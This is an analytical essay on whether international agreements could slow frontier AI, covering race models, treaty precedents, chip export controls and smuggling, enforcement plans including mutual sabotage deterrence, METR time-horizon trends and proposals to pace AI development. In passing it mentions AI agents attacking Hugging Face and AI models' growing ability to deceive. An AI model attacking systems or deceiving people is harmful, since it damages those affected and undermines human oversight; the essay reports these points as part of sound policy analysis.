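Roussel and colleagues also argue that this fear is growing, but much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which show what researchers and the public think. Two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins fits the first table better than the second. In a June paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries,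 and their talks since then have not limited what either may build.

Real rivals can also change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can do so while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but does not by itself rule out a race.

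In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its newest AI until release can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, an agreement should require governments to declare the AI models that companies use internally as well as those they sell.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

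When more than two countries are involved, each may also be tempted to stay out and let the others do the work. In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett studied which environmental treaties could last despite this temptation. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose ten countries can each pay 5 for a measure that brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten act, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. But if one left and the other nine continued, it would get 9 × 2 = 18. Countries therefore keep leaving until the treaty has three members, who each get 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. If one of these left, the other two would each get 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. The treaty is therefore stable with three members, even if there are a hundred countries instead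 of ten.

An agreement with only three members would be a very poor result for the climate, but it might be a good one for frontier AI, because so few countries have frontier developers.

To make larger treaties work, Barrett proposed changing the payoffs. In the example, joining costs a country 5 and brings it 2, for a net cost of 3. If members refused to trade some valuable good with outsiders, and this cost each outsider 4, everyone would join. For the threat to be credible, carrying it out must not hurt the members too much. The threat also works only once the treaty has enough members, since few countries would care if three small economies stopped trading with them.

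### What made older treaties succeed or fail

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of Barrett's remedy. Its members stopped trading the gases with countries outside the treaty. The treaty could take effect only after countries that consumed two-thirds of the world's supply of the gases had joined, so outsiders faced a large closed market from the start. Rich countries also paid poor ones the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

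However, the rich countries had strong reasons to act, because a thinner ozone layer causes skin cancer and companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes. Breaches also leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was making one of the banned gases again. Air samples pointed to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those other members got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. Most members gain from complying because their neighbours comply too. Some, such as South Korea, also risked losing American protection if they sought nuclear weapons. President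 Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty failed when a government valued the bomb more than anything other countries could take away. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a weapon in 2006 and has lived under sanctions ever since. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal three years later, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents for using force against forbidden AI projects, but in both cases powerful countries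 were attacking weaker ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Other members could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

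Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme and later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological weapons. Such suspicion can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt, and inspectors might have reduced it. But in 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats.

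The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. Its members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. It probably helped that few generals valued a weapon that the wind can blow back at their own troops.

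Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection in another member's territory, but none ever has. In Syria's case, the members could verify a breach much better than they could punish it. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its air force later used chemical weapons again. Inspectors worked out who was responsible, and the other members suspended Syria's vote, but Russia protected its ally with its veto in the Security Council.

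AI resembles each of these cases only in part. Countries gave up ozone-destroying gases once they could buy substitutes, and many gave up biological and chemical weapons because they had better ones, but there is no substitute for an AI that designs better AI. Governments also expect economic gains from AI that they never expected from chemical weapons. And the NPT let the great powers keep their own weapons while restraining everyone else, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the two countries best able to punish others.

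A nuclear treaty can also survive a failure. North Korea's bomb is dangerous, but 20 years later the NPT still does much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence, built anywhere outside the agreement, would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. If so, the agreement must never fail, and no arms treaty has met that standard. If the danger instead grows with the number of careless developers, an agreement would be worth having even if some developers evaded it.

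Punishment would also have to come much faster than it did for Iran, because a very large training run can be over in a month. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006.

### Chip export controls

A country that wants frontier AI needs chips that only a few companies can make, which gives a would-be enforcer leverage. The United States already uses this leverage to enforce an AI rule abroad. Since October 2022, it has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. China never agreed to this rule, and selling the restricted chips is legal there.

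Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. Even at the low estimate, a single developer with all the chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in ten days, but the chips were split among many buyers.

Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave a median of 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allowed for 10% to 80%.

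Other estimates are similar but not independent. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. An analyst for the ChinaTalk newsletter used that work to estimate 194,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI also used part of it. Trade records provide a separate clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

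US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which allegedly sent much of it to China. They added a Chinese businessman to the case in December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They allege that the scheme used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left. The new indictment also describes a role for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Epoch AI had counted as a separate case, so Epoch AI's list may include some chips twice. In another case, police arrested the owner of a California company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

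These are allegations, and at least one of the Super Micro defendants is still awaiting trial. But if the story about the replicas is true, inspectors could not verify a treaty just by counting chips. They would also have to check that the machines in the racks work.

Smuggling weakens the export controls on chips, but they still have an effect. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a large share of China's computing power but only about 3% of the world's. Anthropic partly credits the controls for the democracies' lead in computing. The company benefits from the controls because they handicap its Chinese competitors, but the lead is real. There should be less smuggling under a treaty that China had accepted, because Chinese police would help look for missing chips, though their help would be of little use if the Chinese government was the buyer.

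Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed a Chinese company to rent chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, so it had no need to smuggle them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, then issued a rule against this, which it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

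Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence since 19 November if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s at 15,824 units each. Linked data centres count as one, and those already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless they belong to an American company.

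With 760 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 38 days. The rule should therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips at one data centre to train a frontier model. A company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, though training one model across them would be slow.

The rule lets the United States regulate a data centre in Malaysia whether or not Malaysia agrees, because the chips depend on American technology. No treaty gives any international body that much power over AI. But every new restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips, and once it can make enough good ones, the threat to withhold American chips will be much weaker.

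### Four plans for enforcement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Miotti drafted a shorter treaty with a similar limit on training in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival countries may restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

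| Plan | Limit | Who checks | What a violator faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10²² | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes |
| Miotti | No systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; safety rules above 10²¹ | Governments report on themselves until they create an agency | A report to the Security Council; the rest is left to later talks |
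| Amodei | Common safety tests, with no fixed cap on training | Members' own regulators or approved testers | Outsiders get no advanced chips or chip-making machines |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No agreed limit | Rivals watch each other | Sabotage, for example by cyberattack |

MIRI's draft is the most complete of the four and would require the most of governments. Its limit is far below the current frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, already took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. With 16, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years. The draft also bans research into more capable AI. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because, by the estimate they use, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

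Critics can fairly object that no government would accept all this, and that a state could abuse the power to track researchers and decide what they may study. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with hotlines and declarations of data centres, then adding stricter measures as governments become more worried. They also acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but think a race is more dangerous, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might hold power that nobody could check.

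A harder problem is that, under the draft, a surprise inspection requires consensus on the coalition's Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies and weapons. The draft does allow any member to attack a forbidden project as a last resort, and the other members promise not to retaliate. This might work against a small country, but it is hard to imagine China tolerating an American air strike because it had once signed such a promise. The draft also requires a country that leaves to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters of chips, but a government that is leaving in order to race is unlikely to want to do either.

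Miotti's treaty would impose its ban before anybody had the power to enforce it. Governments would report on their own chips and promise to negotiate about an agency that could check them. The NPT also left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA, but the IAEA was already 13 years old when the NPT took effect. Miotti's limit is also out of date. The treaty would forbid countries to train, possess or use systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and people have since downloaded open-weight models above that limit, including DeepSeek-R1. The parties would review the limit every year, though Miotti expected them to lower it.

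Amodei's coalition is the closest to Barrett's remedy. Members would get chips, faster access to AI's benefits and a common defence, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. The main objection is that the coalition could intensify the race with China. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has strong reasons to steal models, make its own chips or even attack first. A country outside the Montreal Protocol could regain trade by giving up some gases, but Amodei's terms would require China to renounce AI-powered repression, which its leaders might regard as giving up power.

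Amodei replies that even if some countries never join, the coalition would leave democracies in the strongest position to contain them. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports his argument, since a country with a large lead is better able to pause, but the country behind may keep racing. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial interests behind Anthropic's proposals. Those interests are a reason to examine the plan carefully, but it could benefit Anthropic and still be a good plan.

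Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the threat of mutual destruction that discouraged nuclear war. Each country knows that its rivals could disable a project they found threatening, so it has less to gain from starting one, even if the countries have no signed agreement and don't trust each other. In the first payoff table, likely sabotage lowers the expected value of racing, just as likely detection does.

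*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such threats could lead to war. If developers protected their projects well against hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. The paper also predicts that deterrence would slow AI down rather than stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they do not advocate attacks. They say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist anyway and suggesting how to keep it stable.

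That reply is less reassuring because AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, which both sides in the Cold War could recognise. A rival's progress in AI is gradual and mostly hidden, so a government might bomb an ordinary data centre or act too late. Deterrence also depends on what governments fear. If they worry about losing the race but not about losing control of AI, they may tolerate a rival's reckless project as long as the rival seems to be behind.

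## Can rules be made as fast as AI advances?

Any plan to limit AI needs governments to do things that usually take them years, while AI keeps changing. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The EU had this problem while writing its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators wrote most of the rules for such models after that, midway through their negotiations.

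### Too early, then too late

Governments can also act too early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

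Amodei has described both halves of the dilemma without naming it. In his September essay, he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In June, he wrote that transparency laws and export controls were not enough but had felt like all that was possible until the evidence of AI's power and risks became undeniable. By then, a great deal of money depended on the technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

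Collingridge worried that late changes would be expensive. If the harm is irreversible, a late change may achieve nothing. But the dilemma is milder when a technology does small harm before great harm, because governments get an early warning, as they did when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Most hospitals and ministries could also still manage without AI agents, so 2026 may be a better time to write rules than 2023 was or 2030 will be.

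### How long treaties take

The table shows how long governments took over five treaties and the EU's AI Act.

| Text | Talks began | Signed | In force | Talks to signature | Signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
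| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months | 1 year 3 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | September 2024 | Not yet | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 3 months so far |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | 3 years 2 months | 7 weeks |

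The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. In the table, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's time runs from the first full American draft, although Ireland had called for such an agreement in 1958. The AI Act's time runs from the Commission's proposal. Using the Act's entry into force as the end date also makes the process look faster, because the Commission could not fine a frontier developer until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

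The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, is the most encouraging example of rules being made quickly. American, British and Soviet diplomats had argued for years about inspections. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they finished the text in ten days. Only three governments had to agree, and each could detect a test in the air from outside the others' territory. They also avoided the hardest problem by leaving out underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more tests underground than they ever had above ground.

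Negotiators on AI could save time in the same way, by limiting only what they already know how to verify. The rules would then cover very large training runs but not what companies do with their models internally. But many forecasters worry most about companies using AI internally to build better AI.

The Montreal Protocol was quick because diplomats had already done much of the work while negotiating a framework convention on the ozone layer between 1982 and 1985. Two months after they signed that convention, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The protocol also lets a large majority of its members tighten the limits on gases it already covers without a new round of ratifications, and they have done so several times. A treaty with a clause like this could keep up with AI much better than the Council of Europe's convention, which can be amended only if every party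 agrees.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took longest, partly because it is the most thorough. Its drafters had to work out which chemicals to list and how inspectors could enter a factory without stealing its secrets, and they needed the Cold War to end. The treaty then needed 65 ratifications to take effect. An AI treaty with real inspections would raise many of the same problems, though it might need far fewer countries to ratify it.

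National and state governments can move faster. California passed SB-53 in under nine months, although its governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies needed neither a treaty nor a vote in Congress. But these rules bind fewer people, or bind foreigners who never agreed to them.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's progress is the "time horizon", published by the evaluation group METR. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success on that curve is 50%.

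An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. The agent usually finishes much sooner, when it finishes at all. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average, and its success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

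The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. Later data suggest that it did. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

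Even people who work on these measurements have underestimated the trend. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, when the leading model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, was at about five. Opus 4.5's successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said that by March her forecast already looked much too conservative.

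She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They concede in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

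The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated the uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But he could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the estimated growth rate.

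Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could make some of the growth up to early 2025 look more impressive than it was. It applies less to the growth since then, because the best models were already well past 30 minutes.

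### What the trend would mean for a treaty

The following figures are an extrapolation. They show what would happen if the trend continued, and nobody knows whether it will.

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles about 8.6 times in five years and grows by a factor of about 380. If it doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times and grows by a factor of about 33,000. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about 4,600 hours in the slower case, or more than two years of full-time work, and to nearly 200 years of full-time work in the faster case. The measure would stop making sense long before it reached 200 years, because METR could not realistically time people on tasks that long.

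The projections are more plausible over shorter periods. The Montreal Protocol took 25 months from the first talks to entry into force. That was the fastest of the treaties in the table that governments built on an existing framework and opened to all countries. In that time, the horizon would grow about 12-fold at the slower rate and 76-fold at the faster one.

Not all rules have to keep up with this growth. A threshold set in FLOP has to be rewritten as models improve, but a duty to report serious incidents doesn't. The horizon also doesn't measure danger, since a model with a long horizon may be harmless if it is well aligned, and one with a short horizon can still help somebody make a weapon.

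### Why real work is harder

Each of METR's original tasks comes with clear instructions, needs no knowledge of earlier conversations, and has a result that a computer can score. Most jobs are different, as METR acknowledges. An agent's performance drops substantially when people score its work as a whole.

The new tasks in the November update show how much judgement matters. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, according to Newsroom America, models improved at designing tests within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones, such as Opus 5.5.

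OpenAI has measured what agents do for its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often they finished a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). A company still needs people to do an essential job if its agents fail at three-quarters of it.

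The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the famous charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he looks at agents' 80% horizon, the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time. He calculates that, for the same models, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. His figures imply that the horizon at OpenAI was only about 12 minutes, and he finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

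Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a day does not mean AI can do a researcher's day of work. His case for slow growth is weaker. In October, OpenAI's agents finished a larger share of the 4–8-hour tasks than they had of the 2–4-hour tasks in March. By that comparison, the length of task they could manage at a modest success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Agents seem to be succeeding at much longer tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. Some of the gain may also have come from the researchers learning which tasks to give them.

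OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because research has many bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would also give legislators more time to protect workers or hospital patients, though not to deal with a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

### When might AI do the research itself?

The most important date for a treaty on frontier AI may be when AI becomes able to take over AI research. After that, capabilities might grow faster than any past trend suggests.

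*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an inside look at Anthropic that METR published in November. METR concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

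Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Such evidence is a poor basis for an international agreement, because a Chinese official who doubted that AI development was speeding up could read the report and find most of the best evidence missing.

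The report nevertheless changed some forecasts greatly. Before it, under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The project derives the 1.7 figure from METR's estimates. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is one a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world.

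| Date of forecast | Source | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

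OpenAI's goal is some evidence that the other dates are not absurd. In September, the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had met an earlier target on time. By its own measurements, OpenAI had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The November forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. They also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and had not worked out why their earlier model was wrong. Forecasts that move by a year or more within months should not set the deadline for a treaty.

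The time horizon is also a weak basis for such forecasts. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

Automating research might not lead straight to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws a strong conclusion about automating research but only a moderate one about superintelligence. He argues that more AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without researchers running out of chips for experiments, so the most pessimistic economists were wrong about that bottleneck. But a shortage of computing power could still slow research later, when AI researchers have more ideas than they can test.

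If talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027 and went as quickly as those on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty would take effect in February 2029. That would be later than every date in the table except late 2029, which Kokotajlo has abandoned.

### How much time could developers buy?

If governments cannot write rules much faster, developers could slow down, as Amodei proposed in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and letting outsiders confirm that this has been done, while training and research continue. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

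His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access, as some banks do with their supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

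Altman and Musk responded favourably, but Karpf objected that the industry should not police itself. He accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. His objection applies mainly to the voluntary part of the plan, because Amodei had also asked governments to require the evaluators.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible American law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit, the most original part, would bar a company from using a significantly better model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A government agency could extend the wait.

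Anthropic also delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on capabilities, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

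Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project answered the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction and published these estimates:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
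| A 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The six weeks amount to a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods on smaller models and apply the improvements to the large one in January. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies to every new model, so the lost time adds up. The estimates for both waiting periods assume that developers observe them the whole time AI is taking over research. The estimate for the longer one also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

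Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. It also doesn't measure Anthropic's main goals, which were to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment. Six weeks of security work would be worth far more than a three-day delay if it prevented a theft. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But the training delay gives diplomats almost no extra time.

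The longer waiting period would help them somewhat. Five months is longer than governments took to finish, sign and ratify the Partial Test Ban Treaty once they had agreed on what to leave out. But counted from the start of talks, every treaty in the table took more than five months.

### Would an American slowdown be enough?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on China. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks Amodei implies that the United States could make the risk very small mostly by itself, though he concedes that Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Amodei's plan does include coordination with China, as well as export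 controls.

If the United States slows AI development alone, it can delay its own progress by only as much as its lead before China catches up. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months, and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies continue at the original American pace. China catches up after 18 months, when American AI is nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. If American companies instead cut their speed to a quarter, China catches up after 12 months, and the delay is again nine months.

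It can buy more if China slows down too. Let L be the lead in months, and let s and c be the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of the full American speed. The delay when China catches up is then

L(1 − s)/(c − s)

If export controls held China to 80% of full speed while American companies went at half speed, China would need 30 months to catch up, and the delay would be 15 months. This is the best argument for Amodei's approach, since 15 months is within the "year or two" he wants. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much of Amodei's essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but agrees with him that the United States has other ways of restraining China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

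As c gets closer to s, the delay grows without limit, and an agreement that held both countries to the same speed would make c equal to s. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, because he doubts researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If he is right, the United States needs China's cooperation. Much of the dispute is about how long alignment research will take, which neither man can know. The United States could also lose its lead suddenly through theft. Lifland and his colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights.

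Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. If China refused to negotiate and kept racing, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing. A three-month pause would use up only a third of a nine-month lead. It would also give China a reason to believe an American offer, if the United States were willing to make one.

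## Which policies suit harms that cannot be undone?

Extra time is useful only if governments use it to make rules that work before the harm happens. The usual alternative is liability, under which a company acts freely but pays for any damage it causes. In 1984 the American economist Steven Shavell worked out when each method is better. Liability suits risks that companies understand better than officials do, and it is cheap to run because courts act only after somebody is hurt. Prior regulation is better when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or when the people responsible might escape a lawsuit.

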